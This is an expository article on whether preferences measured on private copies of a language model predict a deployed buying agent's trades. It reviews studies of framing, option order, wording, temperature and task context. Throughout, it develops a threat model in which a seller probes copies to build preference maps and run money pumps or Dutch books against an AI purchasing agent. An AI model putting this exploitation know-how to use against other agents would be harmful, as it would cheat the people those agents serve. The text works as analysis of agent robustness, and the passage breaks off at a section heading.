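# Prompt and Framing Sensitivity: Do Preferences Measured on Offline Copies Predict an AI Agent's Live Trades?

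## Preference maps, offline copies and frames

An AI agent is a language model that chooses, bargains or buys on behalf of a person or a firm. Many agents run on models that anybody can pay to query, so the other party to a deal can often question the same model in private before the deal begins.

An office-furniture wholesaler has a customer that uses an AI agent to buy chairs, and the wholesaler knows or guesses which model the agent runs on. It opens an account with the same provider and asks the model whether it would choose a mesh chair or a leather one, the leather one or a cheaper fabric one, whether it would pay $20 more for a longer warranty, and what odds it would accept on a delivery arriving by Friday. The answers give the wholesaler a preference map, a record of what the model prefers, what it would pay and what odds it would accept. The deployed agent runs on the same model,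 but its instructions mention a budget and an employee with a bad back, it has just read three product reviews, and its operator has chosen the sampling settings. The wholesaler can see none of this. If it hopes to profit from regularities or inconsistencies in the agent's choices, it is called an exploiter, and it needs a map that predicts the agent's trades.

The wholesaler questioned an offline copy, an instance of the model that an exploiter can question privately, cheaply and repeatedly, and that keeps no memory between sessions. A salesperson who tries an outrageous price on a human buyer learns the reaction once, and the buyer remembers the attempt. The wholesaler can try that price, close the session, and try a slightly lower one on a copy in the same state as before. Asking the same question a hundred times shows how often the model gives each answer. The wholesaler can rehearse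 a whole negotiation, then return to the third offer and change it to see how the negotiation would have gone. Being able to ask many questions also matters because the number of comparisons needed to test whether preferences are consistent grows quickly with the number of options, and human subjects tire. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) points out that researchers can collect a model's answers to synthetic choice problems cheaply and in large numbers. Andrews wants the answers for evaluating and training models, but an exploiter can collect them the same way.

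### How a language model produces a choice

A language model works on text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an agent this text usually has several parts. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's message asks for something, and retrieved text (product pages, emails, search results) comes in from outside while the agent works. The software joins all of it into one sequence. From the whole sequence the model computes a score z for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

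p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

If the sequence ends with a request to answer "A" or "B", and the score of "A" is 1 higher than that of "B", then, ignoring all other tokens, the model answers "A" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always as the temperature approaches zero. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what the next one will be, unless the temperature is very low or the gap between the scores is wide. The scores also depend on every token in the sequence. Adding a sentence anywhere in the prompt, even an irrelevant one, can change the gap, and when the gap is narrow, a modest change is enough to reverse which answer is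 more likely. Models that reason before answering first write intermediate text, which becomes part of the sequence that produces the answer. Here, a model "prefers" A to B only in the sense that it chooses A more often than B.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

An exploiter with a map might use either of two classic schemes. One, a money pump, is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting goods with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic with three job contracts on offer, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The academic starts with A and gives the dean a $20 bribe to replace it with C, which the academic prefers. Another $20 replaces C with B, and another $20 replaces B with A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

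The scheme assumes that what it is rational for an agent to do at each step does not depend on the steps already taken, an assumption raised in the discussion forum question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*. A deployed agent whose conversation record includes the earlier swaps could notice that it is about to buy back what it gave away. The copy's lack of memory between sessions therefore helps the exploiter find a cycle, but the exploiter may be unable to use it on a live agent that remembers earlier swaps within a session.

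A Dutch book is the betting counterpart of a money pump. It is a set of bets, at the agent's own prices, on which the agent loses whatever happens. In the standard form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent pays qS for a bet that returns S if a proposition is true and nothing if it is false. S is the stake, and q, the price per unit of stake, is the betting quotient. The entry gives the example of an agent whose quotient is 0.51 for both a proposition and its negation. A bookmaker sells the agent a one-dollar bet on each, for a total of $1.02. Exactly one of the bets wins and returns $1, so the agent loses two cents whether or not the proposition is true.

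Both schemes work only if the recorded preferences or prices still hold at the time of the trade. If the academic no longer prefers C to A once the dean is in the room, the first swap never happens, and an exploiter who has bought goods to run the cycle may be left holding them.

### Choice with frames

Economists developed a notation for this problem to describe human choices. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) represent a choice situation as a menu A, the set of available alternatives, and a frame f, observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but still affects the choice. An extended choice function c selects one element of A for each pair, written c(A, f). Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot, the option that an online retailer has marked as the default, and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue.

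For the wholesaler, A might be the mesh, leather and fabric chairs. The evening's questions came under some frame f0, say a bare question with no system prompt, so the map records c(A, f0). The live trade yields c(A, f1), where f1 is whatever surrounds the choice in the deployed agent's prompt. Description invariance is the assumption that the frame does not affect the choice: c(A, f) = c(A, f′) for every menu A and any two frames f and f′. Anyone who uses a preference map to forecast live trades assumes at least that c(A, f0) = c(A, f1) for the menus on offer. A language model's choices are random draws, so the equality has to hold between probabilities. If the copy chose the mesh chair 80% of the time, the deployed agent should choose it at about the same rate.

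Some differences between prompts give an agent a reason to choose differently, and these are not differences of frame. Salant and Rubinstein exclude from frames any information that bears on the merits of the options. For a matchmaker, for example, the best candidate depends on who the partner will be. If the agent passes over the leather chair because its instructions mention a bad back, it has responded to a reason. The map mispredicted its choice, but the agent is still consistent. If it passes over the chair because the seller listed it second, that is a framing effect, and an inconsistency that someone could try to exploit through trades. Andrews similarly counts it as a failure of rationality when rewording a formal problem changes a model's answer. But he advises testers to fix one role for each batch of questions, because it is not clear that a model's answers should agree across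 roles. A real agent's deployment context, meaning its task, system prompt, user data and retrieved text, typically contains both reasons and mere frames.

An agent can be coherent under each frame and still have no single set of preferences. Salant and Rubinstein define a class of choosers who have a separate ordering of the options for each frame and always pick the highest-ranked option on the menu. Suppose the agent ranks mesh over leather over fabric when asked a bare question, but leather over fabric over mesh when it sees a page with the leather chair at the top. Neither ordering contains a cycle, so the wholesaler could test the copy for consistency under the bare question indefinitely without finding a problem or learning about the other ordering.

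A careful exploiter could question the copy under many frames and keep only the preferences that are the same every time. These are the most likely to hold in a live trade, but they cannot produce a money pump by themselves. If an agent has one ordering per frame, and chooses x over y and y over z in every frame, then it also chooses x over z in every frame, so these preferences can never form a cycle. A money pump against such an agent needs at least one preference that changes with the frame, and such preferences are less dependable.

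Records of past deals do not remove the difficulty if the exploiter never saw the prompts behind them. Salant and Rubinstein prove that, without further assumptions, any pattern of chosen options could have come from some frame-dependent chooser. An offline copy at least lets the exploiter set the frame.

### Fitting a map

Ten chairs make 45 pairs, few enough to ask about every one. Five hundred options make 124,750 pairs, so a preference map of that size has to be a statistical model, fitted to some of the pairs and used to predict the rest. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted models of this kind to the choices of a range of language models. They wanted to learn what the language models value, and their experiments involved no trading, but an exploiter could follow the same procedure.

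Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Each query presented two of them as options A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and required a one-letter answer. They collected 20 answers per pair, ten in each order, and recorded the share for each outcome. Twenty answers give only a coarse estimate of that share. If each answer were a coin toss, the share would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. They found this sufficient because the fitted model pools information across thousands of pairs.

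They queried 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. They started with a random set in which every outcome appeared in two comparisons and fitted a model to the answers. To focus on the pairs whose order was least certain, they then repeatedly added pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted values and had appeared in few comparisons so far, refitting the model each time.

The model itself is Thurstonian, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a normal distribution, which has a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability that the language model chooses x over y is the probability that x's draw exceeds y's:

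P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.4 and both have a spread of 0.5, the formula gives x an 80% chance of being chosen over y. If both spreads are 1.0, the chance falls to 66%. Fitting means adjusting the 500 means and 500 spreads until the predicted probabilities match the recorded shares as closely as possible. The fitted model also predicts choices between outcomes that nobody compared directly, which is why it would be valuable to an exploiter.

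On pairs held back from the fitting, the fitted utilities of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, predicted the favoured outcome in 92.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Accuracy rose with general capability across the 23 models studied. The preference cycles that a money pump needs became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

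Later work has confirmed part of this picture and disputed another part. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied the same fitting method to seven newer models in four subject areas and predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, although offering a model its favoured outcomes as a reward did not improve its work. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new variants of the original outcomes. They took 100 outcomes from the original list and wrote six variants of each, three with less of the quality that made it worth choosing and three with more, then compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent chooser should pick the outcome at least as often each time that quality increases. GPT-5.4 met this standard in only 41.3% of the 3,000 resulting sequences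 when it answered directly, and in 58.6% when it reasoned first.

That criterion is strict, since one small dip disqualifies a whole sequence. The result is also compatible with high accuracy on held-out pairs, because two outcomes drawn at random from a list that runs from a coffee mug to an asteroid strike usually differ greatly in value, so the choice between them is easy to predict. The newer test uses small steps, and most differences in commerce are also small. A wholesaler who has recorded that the agent takes a chair with a five-year warranty over a rival's chair will assume that it would still do so if the warranty were seven years, but inferences of this kind often failed in the test.

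### What the robustness checks covered

Mazeika and colleagues tested in five ways whether the utilities they measured in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were an accident of wording. They translated the questions and outcomes into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They rephrased the question, and replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. They also placed the question after long, unrelated logs of software engineering work. For each variation, they refitted the utilities and correlated them with those from the other versions. The correlations were all high, and far above those with randomly generated utilities. Over ten successive stages of a software log, the utilities of seven sampled outcomes hardly drifted. Changing the sampling temperature barely changed the fitted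 means, with correlations above 0.99.

This is substantial evidence for a limited form of description invariance. The translation check is especially demanding because it replaces nearly every token in the prompt and keeps only the meaning, so a preference map that stays the same after translation is not an artefact of particular English words.

Utilities can correlate highly across 500 varied outcomes even if many similar outcomes change order between frames. Suppose utilities under two frames follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95. A random pair of outcomes then changes order between the frames about 10% of the time. For a pair only a fifth of a standard deviation apart under the first frame, such as a seller's two similar chairs, the chance of a reversal is about one in three.

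Option order raises a related problem. Some models, when nearly indifferent between two outcomes, always answer "A" or always answer "B", regardless of which outcome has that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. In support, they show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit much better. GPT-4o, offered $3,000 or a car, answered "A" in either order, but it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 regardless of order. Averaging is a sensible way to find out what a model values, but a live trade presents the options in only one order. When the preference map shows an even split between the car and $3,000, the agent making the trade almost always takes whichever is listed first.

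The authors also acknowledge a limitation that matters for trade. Their prompts don't specify a starting point, so each model can assume its own, and a model that assumed cancer was already cured might put little value on news of a cure. A purchasing agent does have a starting point, such as forty chairs in the storeroom, and its prompt may include it.

In the same study, a single opening sentence telling the model that it was a named politician changed its utilities throughout the map. The utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of a simulated Donald Trump. This does not count against the map of the model's default behaviour, because an instruction to impersonate somebody should change the answers. But it leaves open the effect of a wide range of prompts that change more than punctuation and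 less than identity. Most deployed agents run on such prompts, which keep the model's default character and give it a job to do.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) bases its main objection on this gap. The software logs in the earlier checks lengthened the prompt but left the task unchanged. The model still had to answer, with a letter, a bare question about which state of the world it would prefer. In the notation of frames, the checks varied f only near f0. A buyer's agent instead chooses between options as one step in making a purchase. When Trhlik and colleagues embedded the same kinds of comparison in tasks such as writing a news article, the rate at which models traded one outcome against another shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

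## Wording, option order and sampling settings

Changes to a prompt that are smaller than a new task can also affect a model's choices. Suppose the wholesaler asks its offline copy 100 times to choose between a mesh chair and a leather one, and it chooses mesh 62 times. The answers are random draws, so another 100 might include 57 or 66 choices of mesh even if the model's preference hasn't changed. The live prompt may also use different wording or list the leather chair first, which can change how often the model chooses mesh. Asking the copy more times reduces the random error but not this shift, because every additional answer comes from the same prompt.

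### Random variation and systematic shifts

Write d for the model's score for the answer "mesh" minus its score for "leather". In the formula for token probabilities, dividing one probability by the other gives odds of exp(d/T). If the model only ever gives these two answers, it therefore chooses mesh with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

At a temperature of 1, d is the natural logarithm of the odds, known as the log-odds.

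The gap is d = v + s, where v comes from the chairs and s comes from the frame. If v is 0.5, and s is 0 for the wholesaler's bare question and −1 for the live prompt, then at T = 1 the copy chooses mesh 62% of the time and the live agent 38% of the time. The wholesaler's figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 answers and about half a point with 10,000. In both cases it is 24 points too high and shows the wrong chair as the more frequent choice.

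The same shift hardly matters when the options are far apart. If v is 4, a frame that subtracts 1 lowers the rate from 98% to 95%. Framing can therefore make a preference map unreliable mostly where it records close choices.

### Temperature

Temperature rescales the whole gap, including the part due to the frame. At T = 0.1, the copy in the example chooses mesh 99% of the time, while the live agent chooses leather 99% of the time. An exploiter who lowers the temperature to get cleaner answers would record almost no noise but mispredict almost every trade.

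If the copy and the agent differ only in temperature, the exploiter can correct for it, because the log-odds are proportional to 1/T. A copy that chooses mesh 62% of the time at T = 1 would choose it 73% of the time at T = 0.5, and mesh remains the most likely choice at any temperature.

This correction works for single-token answers. A model that reasons first may draw hundreds of tokens before it answers, and temperature affects every draw. Once the reasoning reaches a choice of chair, the final gap is usually very wide, so most of the randomness in the choice comes from the reasoning text. The exploiter therefore can't convert results between temperatures with a simple formula and has to question the copy at the agent's temperature.

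In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how much temperature matters for choices with no right answer. Five fairly small models chose between two numbers or two first names, and four also chose between two fictional cities. Each model made 20,000 comparisons per subject, covering 200 pairs in both orders and 50 wordings. The researchers calculated how often each model chose, for example, the larger number or the name more popular among recent babies. For three of the models, they repeated the number and name comparisons at temperatures of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1. Most of the rates changed by a percentage point or less, and the largest change was about five points. This fits the very high correlations across temperatures that Mazeika and colleagues found, though neither result rules out large changes in a few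 close pairs.

### Identical requests at temperature zero

Identical requests to a shared server often produce different text, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the software works from left to right, and 0.1 if it does the subtraction first.

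The differences come from how many requests the server handles together. It groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and the software may divide up its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. The same request can therefore be rounded slightly differently at a busy moment than at a quiet one. Another common explanation is that the many parts of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this doesn't account for the differences. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result every time.

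To see how much this matters, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight Qwen model, at temperature zero and with reasoning off. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a separate speed test, the best version of the new software took 42 seconds to do a job that took the standard software 26 seconds.

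Rounding can change a one-letter answer only if the two top scores are almost equal, so it adds little noise to a map built from such answers. It matters more for a rehearsed negotiation, because long replies contain many near-ties and one different token can alter everything that follows. Even at temperature zero, the wholesaler can resubmit the conversation up to its third offer and get a different reply than before.

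### Which services let callers set the temperature

Callers cannot set the temperature on many current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that level, so callers cannot set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, and they accept a temperature when reasoning is off. The same rule applies to log-probabilities, the token probabilities that a service can return with an answer. An exploiter who can read them learns the choice rate for a one-token answer from a single query. When reasoning is on, the exploiter has to estimate the rate from repeated queries.

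Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature except 1.0, according to *Class*, an Anthropic reference page for programmers. Anthropic also warns there that a temperature of 0.0 does not make results fully deterministic. The October 7, 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* lists temperature among the settings that can cause an error when developers move from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5. An entry from November 3 implies that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the temperature setting.

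According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, setting a custom temperature has no effect on the model and doesn't trigger an error. An exploiter who requests a temperature of zero therefore gets answers at the default setting, and may wrongly record them as noise-free. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly recommends not changing the temperature for Gemini 3 models in general. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can still choose any temperature.

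These restrictions help an exploiter by removing one possible mismatch, because if nobody can change a model's temperature, the offline copy and the live agent share it. But the exploiter also can't lower the temperature to reduce noise, so they have to pay for more queries.

### Option order

A position effect is a change in how often a model chooses an option, caused only by where the option appears. Suppose a model picks the first of two chairs 70% of the time, whatever the chairs are. The wholesaler follows good practice and lists mesh first in half of its queries and leather first in the other half. The copy chooses mesh 70% of the time when mesh is first and 30% when leather is first, so the map records 50%, the same as for a model that chose between the two at random. But if the live page always lists mesh first, the agent buys mesh 70% of the time.

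In this case, the gap has v = 0 and s = +0.85 or −0.85, depending on the order. Balancing the orders cancels the two shifts, but a live trade uses only one order, so it includes that shift in full. Lowering the temperature increases the discrepancy. The agent picks the first chair 84% of the time at T = 0.5 and always picks it near zero, while the balanced record stays at 50%.

The wholesaler can avoid the problem by keeping a separate rate for each order in which the options are listed. Fifty answers per order are enough to tell the 70% model from the one that chooses at random, since the 40-point difference between orders is more than four times its standard error. The wholesaler then needs to know the order the live agent sees. It knows this if the agent reads the wholesaler's own page, but not if the agent compiles a list from several shops. Longer lists are harder to cover, because ten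 chairs can appear in 3,628,800 orders.

Blumer and colleagues measured position effects that varied both by model and by subject. In their main runs, at a temperature of 1, the models chose the first-listed option at these rates:

| Model | Numbers | First names | Fictional cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 51% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 82% | 51% |
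| GPT-5 Mini | 48% | 51% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 57% | 57% | not tested |

Option order hardly affects Claude Haiku 4.5's choices between cities, but it strongly affects its choices between names. With GPT-5 Mini, the option listed second has a large advantage for cities but only a slight one for numbers. An exploiter who measures a position effect on one kind of product therefore has poor evidence about the effect on another.

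Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82% of the time at all three temperatures. If every pair had the same gap, the formula would predict about 90% at T = 0.7 and almost 100% at T = 0.1. The constant rate suggests that the model's individual choices were already almost fixed at T = 1, and that it took whichever name came first for some combinations of pair and wording and the same name in both orders for others. If those were the only two patterns, the model took whichever name came first in about 64% of cases, because 64% plus half of the remaining 36% makes 82%. Identifying which trades depend on order requires recording the results for the two orders separately.

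Balancing can even produce a ranking that the model never follows. Suppose the wholesaler questions the copy about three chairs under two prompts that differ only in the order of the options, and then averages the results:

| Choice | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh over leather | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |
| Leather over fabric | 45% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Mesh over fabric | 90% | 60% | 75% |

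With the options in their original order, the copy ranks the chairs mesh, fabric, leather. With the order reversed, it ranks them leather, mesh, fabric. Averaging the two gives mesh, leather, fabric, which matches neither ranking.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave five models pairs of short stories, each about someone breaking a moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. The stories covered seven principles at six levels of severity, and the models saw every pair in both orders. Choice rates came from the probabilities of the first token, with reasoning off. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, one for each model and severity level, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or changed which choices failed to fit any ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders at three of the six severity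 levels. At one level, Grok ranked a principle first in one order and second from last in the other.

In 24 of the 60 separate sets, no single ranking fitted the model's majority choices. After Wasson and colleagues averaged over option order and severity, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the sets that went into it. Order is only part of the explanation, because the average also combined different levels of severity, and a model might have good reason to rank mild violations differently from serious ones. Still, averaging over order can hide cycles that exist under a particular order, which is a problem for an exploiter because a money pump depends on cycles.

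### Wording

Research on how small prompt changes affect language models began with tasks that have correct answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied formatting details such as separators, spacing and capital letters in prompts that contained a few worked examples. On some tasks, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. That model is now very old, and the study measured accuracy, not preference, but the result made researchers wary of relying on a single prompt.

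*Bouba Beats Kiki* tests the effect of wording on preferences more directly, using 50 wordings of one question. Blumer and colleagues began with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model paraphrase it repeatedly. They tested the wordings on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared the results on 21 measures, such as how often the model chose the first-listed city. On every measure, the results differed between wordings by more than random draws would explain. Some differences make sense. When asked which name it "would put first", the model nearly always chose the alphabetically first one. Others have no obvious explanation. For example, "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" sometimes gave unusual results.

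The effect of option order also depended on wording. Commands tended to favour the first-listed option more than questions did. Wordings with an inserted phrase, such as "Which name, from the pair, gets your vote?", seemed to favour the second, at least for names and cities. These tendencies carried over between subjects, so a wording that favoured the first-listed name was likely to favour the first-listed city too. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini showed similar correlations.

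This regularity is useful to a wholesaler trying to exploit a purchasing agent, who could measure the effect of a wording on any convenient material and apply the result to chairs. But the wholesaler has to know the wording. The agent may never be asked which chair it prefers. It has an order to fill, and it may compare the chairs in its own words while reasoning, where the wholesaler cannot read them.

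A model's apparent consistency also depends on the wording. In a separate analysis, Blumer and colleagues compared every possible pair in both orders and calculated the smallest share of choices they would have to reverse to get a perfect ranking. For numbers, the share was 0.2% with "which one would you put first?" and about a third with "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" For names, it was between 10% and 28% for nearly all the wordings, but 7% when the researchers used the majority choice across the 50 wordings for each comparison. As with option order, pooling the results made the choices look more consistent than they were under nearly all the individual wordings.

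It is harder to tell whether newer models are less sensitive to wording. Blumer and colleagues split the variance in their results into parts due to wording, the pair of options being compared, and random noise. For choices between numbers, wording accounted for 10.2% of the variance in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.6% in its successor, Gemini 3 Flash. For cities, the share fell from 3.0% to 1.3%. For names, it barely changed, at about 5%, although the newer model's choices varied less overall. In Gemini 3 Flash, the effect of wording on numbers and names was no longer distinguishable from noise.

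Other models showed more sensitivity. In GPT-5 Mini, which reasons before it answers, wording accounted for 7% to 10% of the variance in each subject, so reasoning does not remove the effect. The share in Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 7% for names to 20% for numbers. The Gemini comparison suggests that sensitivity can shrink from one generation to the next, but it covers only one pair of models. The researchers chose small models to save money, and larger ones may behave differently.

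An exploiter can measure how much wording affects its own map by spreading its queries over several wordings. Suppose the wholesaler asks about mesh and leather in ten wordings, 20 times each, and the ten resulting rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. Random draws alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. Because variances add, wording accounts for √(20² − 11²), or about 17 points. If the live prompt uses another, similar wording, the average of the ten rates will typically miss the live rate by about 18 points, compared with about 24 points if all 200 queries had used one wording. No number of queries will bring the typical error below about 17 points unless the wholesaler learns how the live prompt is worded.

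Some preferences hold under almost any wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the names of ancient and mythological cities, and avoided names based on medieval trades, in essentially all 50 versions of the question. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also found both stable and shifting preferences, but it changed the instructions instead of paraphrasing a question. It asked six models to plan a story by selecting from 200 narrative constraints, and shuffled the list for every run. The models selected style constraints about 1.8 times as often as event constraints, and this preference stayed the same whether the instructions were neutral, stressed quality or stressed creativity. But under the creative instructions they selected setting constraints 36% more often than under the neutral ones, and character constraints 29% less often. A request for creativity is arguably a reason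 to choose differently, so these shifts are weaker evidence of framing effects than the results from paraphrases.

A model can also become less sensitive to a prompt's wording while becoming more sensitive to its content. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its earlier models and more sensitive to information in its context. For instance, unclear or conflicting guidance in a file the model reads may cause it to stop work early.

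## System prompts, assigned tasks and retrieved text

A deployed agent's prompt contains a task, and may also contain an assigned role and web pages written by other people. Such a prompt differs more from the wholesaler's bare question than a reworded version would, and the wholesaler may be less able to guess what it contains.

### The same choice in five tasks

In an experiment published in June 2026, Trhlik and colleagues isolated the effect of the task by giving five language models the same pairs of options in five different tasks. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

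In four of the five prompts, they placed one line before each question and another after it. For the news task, the first line was "You are writing a news article" and the last was "Write a news article and declare which option you prefer." The other three tasks were a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog (video diary) script. The fifth prompt, which they call neutral, had only a closing line, "Write a comparison and declare which option you prefer." The model then wrote up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. None of the prompts named a person for the model to impersonate, unlike those in the earlier experiment with simulated politicians.

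In the first experiment, each model compared 15 countries on six traits, such as vibes, how cool the people are and life expectancy. Within each task, it saw every pair of countries 20 times in each order. Trhlik and colleagues then compared the tasks two at a time, testing for each trait whether the choices differed more than chance would explain. The choices did differ in 37% of the 300 comparisons. The test excluded answers that changed with the order of the options, about a fifth of the total.

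To compare the effects of assigned tasks with those of smaller changes, the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded lines and at five other temperatures. They counted a difference as significant at p < 0.05, which about 5% of comparisons should meet by chance even if nothing has changed.

| What changed | Comparisons | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
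| Task | 60 | 22 (37%) | 3 |
| Wording | 30 | 3 (10%) | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 (5%) | 7.5 |

By this test, the effect of temperature was indistinguishable from chance, and the effect of wording was barely larger. But the rewording was mild, such as changing "writing" to "producing" in the news prompt. Blumer and colleagues tried 50 wordings of one question and found differences on every measure, so the comparison does not show that wording has little effect in general.

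The percentages also count detectable differences without measuring their size. When Llama-3.3-70B had to answer without writing anything first, 41 of the 60 comparisons between tasks were significant, up from 22, even though the gap in rank between the Global North and the Global South varied less from task to task. Its answers had become more consistent, which made small shifts easier to detect. Changing the task moved a country by about one place out of 15 on the subjective traits, while rewording moved it by about a third of a place on average.

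### Ordering goods and setting prices

The second experiment used 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues had studied. The outcomes covered money gained or owed, human lives in different regions, animals, powers gained by AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events such as a nuclear war. For each task, each model compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order. Trhlik and colleagues then fitted a separate set of utilities for each task, with "no change" fixed at zero.

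The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly depended on the task. Rankings from different tasks correlated at 0.96 on average, and mass extinction and nuclear war stayed near the bottom in all of them. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Outcomes about animals or human lives moved the most, and those about world events moved the least.

The assigned task can reverse a ranking that involves human deaths. For six of the seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the vlog task and for none in the other three tasks.

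A wholesaler could use such a map to rank goods that differ greatly in value, but not three similar chairs. As with the earlier robustness checks, similar outcomes can change rank even when the correlation across varied outcomes is high.

Setting prices requires an exchange rate between outcomes as well as a ranking of them. The exchange rate is how much of one outcome a model treats as worth a given amount of another, and Trhlik and colleagues measured it as the ratio of two utilities. Suppose a desk, a chair and a lamp have utilities of 4, 2 and 1 in one task, and 4, 3.6 and 1 in another. The ranking is the same in both tasks, but the desk is worth two chairs in the first and about 1.1 chairs in the second.

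Shifts of this kind were common. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models:

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Largest exchange rate divided by smallest (median pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
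| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its task in the country experiment too, and the smallest Llama model was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that more capable models are less sensitive. Claude was also unusual in how much its ranking of money outcomes, which matter most to a trader, changed with the task. Its rankings in the two least similar tasks correlated at only 0.60, because it ranked debts higher when it was writing a Reddit post.

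When Trhlik and colleagues used $1 million or $100 million as the reference amount, the rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median. They conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double from one task to another. That follows if utility is proportional to money, but if each tenfold increase in money adds the same amount of utility, the monetary equivalent changes far more. For example, if $10,000 has a utility of 4 and $1 million has a utility of 6, an outcome whose utility rises from 4 to 6 gains only 50% in utility, but its monetary equivalent grows a hundredfold. The problem is milder for chairs, because utility is close to proportional to money over a narrow range of prices.

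The headline ratio overstates the error from a single change of task. Random error alone makes the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest, and the ratio can become very large when one of the utilities is near zero. The typical factor between two tasks, 1.55, is a better guide. Written reasoning also seems to increase the shift. Qwen3-30B's median ratio of largest to smallest was 1.36 when it answered with only a label, and more than 2 when it reasoned in writing first.

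If a copy values a longer warranty at $40 in one task, the factor of 1.55 means that the agent would typically value it at about $26 or $62 in another. A wholesaler that asks $40 would lose the sale if the agent's value is $26 and forgo $22 if it is $62. Averaging over several tasks helps a little. If the logarithms of the rates are normally distributed across tasks, a map averaged over five tasks would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4, and adding more tasks would barely improve it. To do much better, the wholesaler has to know which task the agent is doing.

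### A bare question is also a context

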